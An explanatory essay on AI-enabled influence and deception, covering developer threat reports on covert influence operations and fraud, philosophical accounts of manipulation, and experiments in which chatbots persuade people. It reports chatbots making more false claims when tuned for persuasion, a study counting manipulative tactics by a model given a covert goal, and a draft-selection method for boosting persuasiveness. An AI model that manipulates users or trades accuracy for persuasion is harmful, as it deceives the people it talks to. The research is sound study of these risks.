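# Whether AI is used to manipulate social relations and deceive the public for advantage

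## The question and the evidence that can answer it

AI systems can produce text, speech and pictures that pass for human work, and governments, political campaigners, companies and criminals use them to persuade and deceive the public. Much of this relies on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to produce text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of it is only persuasion, an attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Some is deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, though philosophers disagree about the details.

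Anthropic, which develops Claude, traced about 70 invented news websites to a French advertising agency, LKM Company (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The agency used Claude to write and rewrite political stories, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of journalists who did not exist. More than 250 fake accounts on X promoted the articles. Most of what Anthropic found drew little visible reaction from real readers.

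Did the agency manipulate the public for advantage? It clearly tried, but the question has four links, and trying is only the first:

1. Use: someone uses AI for covert or deceptive influence.
2. Reach: the output gets in front of real people.
3. Effect: it changes what those people believe or do.
4. Advantage: the user gains something over others as a result.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, lists confirmed use of AI in real influence operations, which settles the first link. Evidence for one link does not establish the next.

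The French network used AI but didn't reach many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a clearer example, in which a Russia-linked operation generated a batch of social media posts with ChatGPT. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. Since the same model wrote all of them, the difference must have come from something other than the model. OpenAI's investigators attributed it mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

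Messages also often reach people without changing what they do. Someone may scroll past a message, disbelieve it, or believe it and do nothing. *Maps Without Destinations* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026), a paper on measuring digital influence, cites Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 meta-analysis of 49 field experiments. Its best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, close to zero effect on which candidate people choose in US general elections, even though those campaigns certainly reached voters.

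One influence operation from before LLMs had an effect but no clear advantage for its organisers. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) describes how the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll" operation in St Petersburg, covertly organised two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston in May 2016. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters turned up. Nimmo first considered this a success but later doubted it. Nobody was hurt, and no outsider knows whether the organisers wanted a crowd, a fight or only photographs.

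### Who seeks an advantage, and what kind

States mostly want to improve opinion of them abroad and quiet their critics. Anthropic removed the account of a Russian-speaking user in Bangui who produced daily pro-Russian and anti-French material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports covered a large effort to silence dissidents at home and overseas.

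Parties and their supporters want votes. In Kenya, one operator ordered posts in batches of 50, some praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and others claiming that the opposition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. It is often unclear who is behind such work, which matters for the fourth link because an advantage has to belong to somebody. Anthropic found no proof that Bangladesh's Awami League took part in a fake-news operation run on its behalf, and could not confirm who the French agency's customers were.

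Companies sell influence as well as buy it. An agency that sells influence may well collect its fee even if no reader changes their mind, so the last link can hold for the seller while the middle two fail for the client. The Kenyan operator used the same template, word for word, to market retail brands.

For fraudsters, the last two links are nearly the same, since the victim's change of behaviour is the payment. Unlike the other actors here, owners of AI systems do not need fake accounts, because users come to them. They can shape a chatbot's answers through training or through its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot, which users usually do not see. An owner might want sales, political favour, or wider acceptance of the owner's own views.

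### Measuring an effect

Langlois-Berthelot and Janin define influence as the difference between what a population does after an intervention and what it would probably have done without it. Nobody can observe the second quantity for the people who received the message. Researchers get round this with a randomised experiment: they assign people by chance to receive the message or not, and those who do not receive it form the control group. Chance makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them estimates what the message did:

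persuasive effect = average outcome in the treated group − average outcome in the control group

In an invented example, a thousand people talk to a chatbot that argues for a policy, another thousand talk to it about cooking, and everyone then rates the policy from 0 to 100. If the first group averages 54 and the second 50, the persuasive effect is 4 percentage points. A percentage point is one step on such a scale, or a difference of 1 between two percentages. If support grows from 40% to 44% of voters, it has grown by 4 percentage points, which is a 10 percent increase.

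Studies use different scales, so researchers often compare them by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points in this example, the effect is 4/25, or 0.16 standard deviations. With groups of this size, chance differences between them leave a margin of roughly 2 points either way, so an effect of 1 point would be hard to distinguish from no effect. An average shift of 4 points could also mean either that everyone shifted a little or that one person in ten shifted by 40.

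Only this kind of evidence directly tests the third link, and its weakness is that the researcher arranged the conditions. Participants in a typical survey experiment have agreed to take part and are focused on the message, and nobody argues the other side. The measured effect is therefore probably larger than that of a post glimpsed in a crowded feed. But a single session may understate the effect that months of daily contact could have. The outcome is usually an answer to a question, which falls short of Langlois-Berthelot and Janin's standard because they count only changes in behaviour.

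Field experiments avoid some of these problems by testing messages in ordinary life. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin discuss the near-zero average for campaign persuasion, but also a study of 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US elections, in which social messages influenced actual voting, notably through friends. So messages can have real-world effects, and who passes them on seems to matter a good deal. But experiments of that size need a platform's cooperation, and people running covert campaigns don't set aside control groups that outsiders could use to measure the effects.

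### What developers see

Most of what the public knows about the first link comes from threat reports, in which AI developers describe misuse they have found and stopped. A developer can watch someone plan a campaign, choose targets and draft the text, whereas a social network typically first sees an operation when its posts are already circulating. Anthropic acknowledges that it loses this view once an operation goes live. After that, its investigators depend on open sources, other companies' data and press reports.

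The cases are also a skewed sample. They include only operators who got caught, and careless operators are presumably easier to catch than careful ones. The Bangladeshi operator, for example, named a program "fake_news_3.py". Anthropic picks its most notable and novel cases and does not present them as typical. It is also reporting on its own product, which gives it its own reasons for choosing what to publish.

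Each developer also sees only how its own models are used. When the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports also described AI models running on the operators' own systems, where no American company could monitor them. We can therefore learn very little about how common the practice is by counting the cases in threat reports.

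These operations are often found to reach almost nobody, but early intervention may be part of the reason. Anthropic attributes the French network's small audience partly to having stopped it early. That is a limited explanation, because the network had at least eleven weeks to find readers. Its sites were publishing coordinated articles on September 11, 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December 2025 onward.

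Operators' own figures are not reliable evidence of an operation's reach. The dashboard of a platform built to sway Malaysian voters recorded millions of views for one senior official. The same software let its user set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million. Anthropic could not verify any of the totals.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators need to compare operations without running an experiment on each. They usually use the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo designed for covert influence operations, meaning organised attempts to sway opinion that hide who is behind them. In his view, outsiders cannot measure changes in opinion while an operation is running. But they can see where its content first appears and whether it "breaks out" into new communities, which it must do before it can change many minds. His examples, all from before the current generation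 of chatbots, show what each category on the scale requires.

| Category | How far the content has got | Example from Nimmo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within a couple of hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread beyond the starting points | A pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts on three platforms, which drew reactions only from itself |
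| Three | Several communities on several platforms, but no mainstream media | The "Pizzagate" and "QAnon" conspiracy theories before the press covered them |
| Four | Mainstream media | A false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations, planted on a fake website, that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake |
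| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, after which its chair resigned |

A category describes an operation at one moment, and the operation can later rise or fall. A category is also better than a raw view count in one respect. News outlets reported that up to 126 million Americans could have seen the Internet Research Agency's content on Facebook, but that number left out every other platform and did not show how often anyone saw the content.

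The scale measures spread, though, which is the second link, and people easily misread it as measuring the third. Nimmo warns that a breakout does not equal impact. One operation in OpenAI's report defended an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook pages had a few hundred followers and a typical post drew fewer than ten reactions, yet OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category Four because some regional news sites had run its articles. A call for violence is enough for Category Six, the highest, even if nobody acts on it. The Houston rallies qualify because the invitation to one of them encouraged people to bring guns.

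Investigators do not always apply the categories strictly either. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence of a wider audience. By Nimmo's definition, the operation looks more like a Category Two.

A deeper problem is that some operations do not need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral and misses those that work by building relationships or joining communities. Anthropic's report describes one such operation, linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, which copied an activist's writing style and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved. The operation rates Category Two, but the number of platforms involved hardly matters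 to the people in those chats.

### Counting fraud

Fraud statistics are attractive because they put the user's gain in dollars. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, are labeled "AI Related", or about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

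The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. The count therefore omits victims who never noticed that a voice was cloned, but includes those who wrongly suspected it and, presumably, those who bought into a bogus "AI trading" scheme that involved no AI. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, out of $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud overall. The FBI takes this gap as a demonstration that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. It could equally mean that most investment fraud did not use AI, and we cannot tell which from the complaints.

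The complaint figures also don't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. AI-related complaints averaged about $40,000 in losses, nearly double the overall average of $20,699, but much of the difference reflects the kind of crime. Investment fraud costs victims far more than most other types, and it makes up a larger share of the AI-related complaints. Among investment fraud complaints, losses averaged roughly $145,000 for those labeled AI-related and $118,500 overall. That gap is proportionally much smaller, and it may have nothing to do with AI.

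Some victims never report fraud, so reported losses understate the total. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, received reports of $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025. For 2024, when reported losses were a little over $12 billion, the FTC estimated that actual losses could have been as high as $195.9 billion. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the FBI's total by a lower factor, 7.1, to estimate losses of $148.2 billion for 2025.

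The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". That figure equals 7.1 times $893 million, so it is subject to every fault in the FBI's label and depends on the assumption that victims of AI-related fraud underreport at the same rate as everyone else. The word "added" is also misleading, because the FBI's total already includes the AI-related complaints.

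Threat reports are better evidence that AI was used than of what its users gained. OpenAI could see scammers, probably in Cambodia, using ChatGPT to run a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers' own messages suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not independently check either figure.

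## When influence counts as manipulation

The fake dating service that OpenAI found is easy to judge, because the scammers lied to people and took their money. Plenty of AI-assisted influence is harder to classify. An operator can change minds using only true statements, and a buyer can be happy with a purchase that AI steered them into. Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh for themselves, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys well over a dozen proposals. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry and revised it in March 2026, defends one of them.

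Four invented cases show what depends on the choice:

- The one-sided chatbot. A campaign for a new tram line offers voters a chatbot that answers questions with true facts, but only facts that favour the tram.
- The paid assistant. Someone asks a general-purpose assistant which vacuum cleaner to buy. It recommends one whose maker pays the assistant's owner, and it doesn't mention the payment. Everything it says about the vacuum cleaner is true.
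- The fake crowd. One operator runs a thousand accounts, each posing as a different local resident. Everything they post about the tram is true.
- The lonely user. A companion app lets people chat with an invented character. When a user is about to log off, the character says that it will be sad and alone. The user knows that it is software and that the company earns more when people stay.

### Bypassing reason

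Ordinary manipulators need their targets to think. A man who makes his friend feel guilty about going away relies on her to reflect on what he said and change her plans. The common idea that manipulation bypasses reason would fit subliminal advertising if it worked as people imagine, with a message flashing past and the viewer buying a Coke without thinking. But if manipulation had to skip reasoning altogether, guilt trips, exaggeration and emotional blackmail would not qualify, and neither would any of the four cases above.

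Loosening the definition to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad. It would then include graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a good suit to a job interview, which gives the panel almost no information about what the applicant is like on other days.

The best reply is to give up the idea of bypassing. Massimo Renzo, whose version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls especially sophisticated, argues that manipulators make people's ability to respond to reasons work against them. The target either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This account fits guilt trips and exaggeration much better, but it leaves open which reasons count. A campaigner who exaggerates the risks of smoking may help a smoker act on health reasons while damaging their grasp of the evidence. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on which of these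 two effects we care about.

### Trickery and pressure

Noggle's own 1996 account started from deception. A liar tries to give someone a false belief, and Noggle argued that manipulators do the same with other states of mind. In his account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Shakespeare's Iago does with Othello's beliefs, attention and emotions.

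This account judges influence by the manipulator's own standards, so *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes it as influencer-centered and treats it as the most significant account of that type. On this view, a zealot who spreads panic about something that also terrifies him isn't manipulating anyone, just as someone who repeats a falsehood they sincerely believe isn't lying. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which influence is manipulative if the belief or emotion it induces is in fact faulty, even if the influencer doesn't think so.

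Nagging is the obvious counterexample, since a child who nags for an ice cream deceives nobody and the parent knows exactly what the child wants. Peer pressure and emotional blackmail can be just as open. These examples support a different view, in which manipulation is pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but takes it anyway because refusing would be awkward. Iago is a counterexample to this view, because he tricks Othello without pressuring him. Most writers on pressure accept that it is only one form of manipulation.

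In 1978, Joel Rudinow joined the two accounts with an "or", defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers the examples but doesn't explain why they belong together. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle tries to explain this by arguing that all manipulation induces mistakes. On his view, a trick produces a mistaken belief or emotion, while pressure gets the target to give in against their own better judgement (philosophers call this akrasia), which is also a mistake. But it's not clear that all pressure works like this. A parent might give in to a child's nagging after calmly deciding that ten minutes' quiet is worth the price of an ice cream, and that looks like a sensible choice.

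### Hidden influence

The account most closely tied to digital technology is in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019). It defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. On this account, covertness matters because someone who notices an attempt to steer them can take it into account and still make their own decision, while someone who doesn't notice acts on another person's plan, thinking it is their own.

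Critics answer with examples of people manipulating others openly. In Anne Barnhill's example, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. In Moti Gorin's example, Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. Adams openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and praising drunkenness. She relapses and loses the promotion.

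Susser and his co-authors reply that neither case is manipulation. If Wilson could not resist, Adams coerced her. If she could, she gave in to bad reasons, but she knew what was going on and the choice was hers. Their reply is consistent, but it means denying that Adams manipulated Wilson, and I suspect few people would deny that.

Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds another objection to the view that manipulation has to stay hidden. Suppose a car salesman plays on a customer's pride by asking what her colleagues will think when they see the car. On this view, he stops manipulating her as soon as she sees through him, even though his behavior hasn't changed. Klenk also worries about the view's effect on policy, because governments might find it easier to teach the public to spot tricks than to restrain the people who play them. He grants that counting attempts at hidden influence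 as well as successes would meet his objection, but Susser and colleagues don't hold that view. It does suit cases like the French agency's, whose invented journalists were a disguise whether or not any reader was fooled.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk himself defines a manipulator as someone who picks a method to get another person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether that method will show the person any reasons they have for doing so. He applies this to the reminders that a meditation app sends. A reminder is manipulative if the designers, wanting to bring people back to the app, would have sent it even if it showed users no reason to meditate. It isn't manipulative if they chose it because it helps people see why meditation is worth their time.

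This account allows manipulation to be open or hidden, and Klenk says it covers all the open cases. Janice's father may not fit it, though, because he thinks she ought to feel guilty and might well say that her parents' fear is a reason to stay at home.

The main objection is that the definition covers far too much. Most sellers don't care whether an advertisement reveals the buyer's reasons, so long as it sells, and parents often use whatever gets a small child moving. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is a common kind of influence and often permissible, so we need a separate moral argument to say when it is wrong. That is a fair reply, but it means that calling a chatbot manipulative is no longer a complaint.

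Klenk first called this feature "carelessness". In a later blog post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he switches to "indifference", because readers had pictured lazy people, whereas a manipulator may plan with great care. One of his examples is fake news, which people often share to show which group they belong to, without wanting to deceive anyone or caring whether it is true.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for a definition. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster of features, none of them essential, that shades into innocent influence. The debate is continuing. In *Manipulation*, an announcement for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, De Marco and Davies scheduled an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026 and replies from four others for March 2027. Barnhill suggests that for practical purposes we can often do without a definition and instead ask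 whether the feature of an influence that made people suspicious is objectionable.

### The four cases

The verdicts below are inferences from the definitions. The first column uses Renzo's version of the appeal to reason because nothing here bypasses reasoning entirely.

| Case | Impaired reasoning | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Indifference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided chatbot | Only if the selection is meant to mislead | Only if the campaign thinks its own case is bad or poses as neutral | No | No, if voters can see whose chatbot it is | No, if the campaign picks facts because they are real reasons |
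| Paid assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on how it sells |
| Fake crowd | Yes | Yes | Only if readers feel pushed to conform | Yes | Yes |
| Lonely user | Yes, if guilt crowds out the user's reasons to leave | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if the company keeps the message only because it works |

A one-sided chatbot can count as non-manipulative under every account of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), also used one-sided information as its baseline. It compared people who talked to a chatbot with a control group who read fixed information cards that also favoured one option, in order to find what a chatbot adds to one-sided information.

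True facts can still mislead. If the chatbot lists the three tram lines that made money and omits forty that didn't, voters will form a false belief about trams in general, and if the campaign knows this, it is tricking them. Whether voters know they are hearing one side also matters, because people allow for omissions when they listen to an advocate but not when they think an adviser is neutral.

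With the paid assistant, the user has a false belief about the adviser, thinking that the recommendation reflects the product's merits when it reflects a payment. Klenk's account is less clear here because it concerns the method of influence, not who profits. A shop assistant on commission can still show customers real reasons to buy, and so could an AI model. If the paid assistant disclosed the manufacturer's payment, the charges of trickery and hidden influence would mostly no longer apply.

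The fake crowd seems the worst of these cases, even though its posts are true. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, sees nothing deceptive in merely exploiting "social proof", the human tendency to follow the crowd. But here the crowd doesn't exist. People reasonably treat the number of others who have independently reached a view as evidence for it, and the operator has faked that evidence in a way that checking each post for accuracy would not reveal.

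The accounts of manipulation disagree most about the app that guilt-trips a lonely user into staying. On the hidden-influence view, a user who stays has simply made a choice, because the guilt trip is in plain sight. Defenders of that view can still condemn the app for its hidden targeting, since the user may not know that the company tried a hundred farewells and kept the one that works best on people like her.

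### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

In most covert campaigns, somebody plainly intends to deceive. The Kenyan operator who ordered posts in batches of 50 knew what they were for. Intent is harder to identify in the companion app's case if nobody wrote the sad farewell. Suppose the company set up its software to test different messages and keep whichever made people stay longest, and the winning message was one that made them feel guilty. No engineer chose that tactic, and the software presumably has no intentions of its own.

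Standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that this is a problem for the usual charge that social media manipulates people, because often there is no such intention or attitude behind the way algorithms choose posts and advertisements. Graff concludes that "manipulation" is the wrong analysis of what is objectionable about these algorithms.

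Other philosophers would drop the requirement of intention, but then they need some other way to exclude accidents. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a post whose authors also wrote the paper "Manipulative Machines", describes a man named Daniel. Another person triggers a sudden desire in him to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but nobody has manipulated him.

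*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* offers a promising answer, which starts from non-accidental influence rather than intended influence. Daniel's craving is an accident, but the app's farewell isn't, because the software kept it for its effect on earlier users. A message's effect can explain why it is there even if nobody had that message in mind.

To avoid manipulation, an influencer has to aim at revealing reasons. Today's language models routinely set out the reasons for and against a choice, and an operator can instruct them to do so. This makes it harder to sustain Klenk's earlier suggestion that machines might be able to influence people only manipulatively, which rested on his doubt that they could grasp what a reason is. The more pressing concern is what the models' owners train and instruct them to do instead of giving reasons.

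Usually we can assign blame without settling any of this. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what the manipulator wants and be reckless about how. A company fits that description well if it rewards its software for keeping people online and never checks how the software does it. Once users have complained, the company also can't claim it didn't know.

Blame is harder to assign when several parties are involved. Noggle points out that dozens of people may work on a single campaign advertisement, and asks whose opinion of the ad's arguments decides whether the ad is manipulative. A chatbot's answer might depend on its developer's training, an operator's system prompt and an advertiser's money, and each party might know only some of what shaped the answer. Recklessness is the easier standard to apply, because we can ask each party what it did to find out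 how the system influences people.

Researchers can also look for manipulative behaviour without knowing anyone's state of mind. In one experimental condition, Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a covert goal, told it not to deceive, and counted how often it used manipulative tactics without being asked to.

### The wrong in the process and the harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from the method of influence, which undermines a person's ability to deliberate even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests. The European Union's AI Act mainly concerns outcomes.

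Wrongful persuasion and bad outcomes can each occur without the other. If the paid assistant recommends the best vacuum cleaner, the buyer loses nothing, but the assistant's owner has still deceived her about the advice. If the tram turns out to be a ruinous mistake, the voters who believed an honest, openly one-sided chatbot suffer a bad outcome, but nobody wronged them by persuading them.

Susser and colleagues object to manipulation even when it leaves nobody worse off. They argue that it can cost people money but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulated people have still made their own choice and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. Defenders of autonomy can reply that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to reach the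 goals they have chosen, as happened to the vacuum buyer, who wanted impartial advice and didn't get it.

In Claudia Mills's version of the complaint, a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and a bad reason may work as well as a good one. The manipulator should be reasoning with the person but uses reasons only for their effect. Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong. In her view, wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right. This dispute makes little practical difference for the paid assistant and the fake crowd, because both involve deception, which is objectionable enough. It matters more for the lonely user. If the app tells no lies that she believes, critics have to show that exploiting loneliness is wrong in itself or point to some other right that the company has violated.

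Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision may be right to do so, though honest help would have been better. Philosophers call such manipulation "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that the manipulation counts against the act but other considerations can outweigh it.

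Akbulut and colleagues take this view and treat all manipulation as harmful to that extent. They also cite Klenk when they define it, although he insists that manipulation is not bad by definition. Anyone reading a count of a model's "manipulative" messages should therefore check which definition it uses, because a tactic Klenk would class as manipulative may be no worse than salesmanship.

### Unequal power

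Even if the vacuum buyer is content, another manufacturer with an equally good product has lost a sale and had no chance to make its case. A similar complaint arises in politics when one party can buy influence that others cannot answer, and it applies even if no one is manipulated. Noggle starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. That includes rational persuasion. Someone who can hold a million honest and persuasive conversations with voters has a great deal of power, and we can object to how unevenly such power is distributed without objecting to any of those conversations.

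The argument is roughly that public debate copes with advocates' omissions because their opponents supply what is missing, which only works if the opponents can reach the same people. If one side can afford a million conversations and the other a thousand, most of the voters who talk to a chatbot will hear one case and no reply. The result may then depend more on budgets than on the quality of the reasons. Volume can also be a tactic itself. The political theorist Andrew Sabl describes "overload", in which a team releases enormous amounts of information and then offers a biased way of making sense of it. A language model makes the first step very cheap, and all of the information could be true.

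One-sided but truthful advocacy can be defended as ordinary politics. Parties, charities and trade unions aren't expected to argue against themselves. They don't have to be dispassionate either. Churchill meant many of his wartime speeches to stir emotions, and Noggle finds it implausible to call them manipulative for that. If the law required balance, somebody would have to decide what counts as balanced, and a government with that power could use it against its critics.

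Keith Dowding proposes a stricter standard, under which persuasion is free of manipulation if speakers offer only the reasons that convince them, appeal only to emotions that they share on the same grounds, and aim at truth or agreement more than at winning. A politician who fears that immigrants will vote for the other party but talks to voters about crime instead fails this test. Many ordinary campaigners would also fail it, because they have no intention of changing their minds. But Dowding claims only that meeting these conditions is enough to make persuasion fair, so failing one doesn't prove manipulation.

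Calling influence manipulation too readily also risks condescension. Sarah Skwire thought that two economists who had condemned a range of marketing practices showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Anyone who explains an election result by AI manipulation needs some evidence beyond their own view that people voted the wrong way.

I think the defence succeeds for the one-sided chatbot, provided the campaign discloses whose chatbot it is. It fails for the fake crowd, since arguing for one side doesn't require inventing supporters. It only partly answers the complaint about unequal power. Rich campaigns were buying television advertisements long before chatbots, and cheap AI could also help the poorer side. But opponents can watch a television advertisement and answer it, whereas they can't hear what a chatbot tells a voter in private. The owner of a popular assistant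 has a further advantage, because rivals can't buy time in its conversations without the owner's consent.

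## How conversation with a chatbot changes opinions

In experiments, conversations with chatbots change people's minds, usually by more than an advertisement or a human persuader does. The largest set of tests is the three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which covered 19 models and 707 political issues and had 76,977 UK participants in total. The research team included members of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

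### The standard experiment

Most of this research uses the same basic design:

1. A participant, recruited through a website that pays people to take part in studies, rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns them at random to a persuasive chatbot or to a control group.
3. The chatbot argues for the statement. It and the participant exchange text messages for between two and ten turns, a turn being one message from each.
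4. The participant rates the statement again.
5. The researchers subtract the control group's average final rating from the chatbot group's.

Researchers compare the chatbot group with a control group because ratings also drift for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Someone may click carelessly the first time, or think harder about an issue because a survey raised it. This happens in both groups, so the comparison cancels it out. Subtracting each person's first rating from their second would be simpler, but it would count this drift as an effect of the chatbot. The first rating is still useful because it lets researchers allow for how much people disagreed to begin with, which makes small effects easier to detect.

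Ideally the control group also has a conversation. Otherwise a difference between the groups might come from ten minutes of typing to an attentive partner rather than from the arguments. In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic.

In the 2025 "levers" study, conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes, and they shifted people's opinions by an average of 9.4 points across versions of the chatbot. To see whether the back-and-forth mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues had other participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead. Conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than its written message did, which made it 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.6 points, or 52%. The comparison doesn't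 quite isolate the effect of dialogue, since a nine-minute conversation presumably also contains much more argument than a 200-word message.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its general abilities, and then post-train it to shape how it responds. The levers study compared models that differed at each stage, and also varied the instructions they received.

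| Change | Added persuasive effect | Change in share of claims rated accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | +1.6 points | Higher for larger models, if post-training is the same |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Sending the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
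| Training on persuasive past conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, within chance | +4.9 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points for the March 2025 GPT-4o |

Bigger models were only modestly more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point difference in persuasiveness between them must come from post-training that outsiders can't inspect. That difference is larger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

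The draft-reply method is the most worrying of these for anyone hoping a few large companies can control the technology. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 drafts at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

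So an operator with modest funds could build a persuasive chatbot that no company could switch off. The obstacle is data, since the method needs tens of thousands of conversations with measured results. Hackenburg and colleagues do not share most transcripts from their 2026 experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasion models.

Each chatbot in the levers study also followed one of eight instructions. The plainest told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and had an effect of 8.3 points. An instruction to supply facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points. Two techniques that human campaigners regard well did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on open questions and shared experiences. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4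 points on average, although other researchers have tested tailored messages in different ways.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective settings would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed with it.

### More persuasive, less accurate

The chatbots in the levers study made 466,769 claims specific enough to check. A model with web search scored each claim for accuracy from 0 to 100, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). The model scored 81% of the claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

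Chatbots were less accurate in several of the conditions where they were more persuasive. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which is over two years older. Under the most persuasive settings, chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across the study.

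Falsehoods may persuade better than true claims, or a model pushed to make more and more claims may run out of true ones. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects the second explanation (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). One experiment offers some support for his view. Researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, and it didn't become more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades. Better evidence comes from comparing chatbots across all conditions. Those that made more false claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims.

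### Candidates and elections

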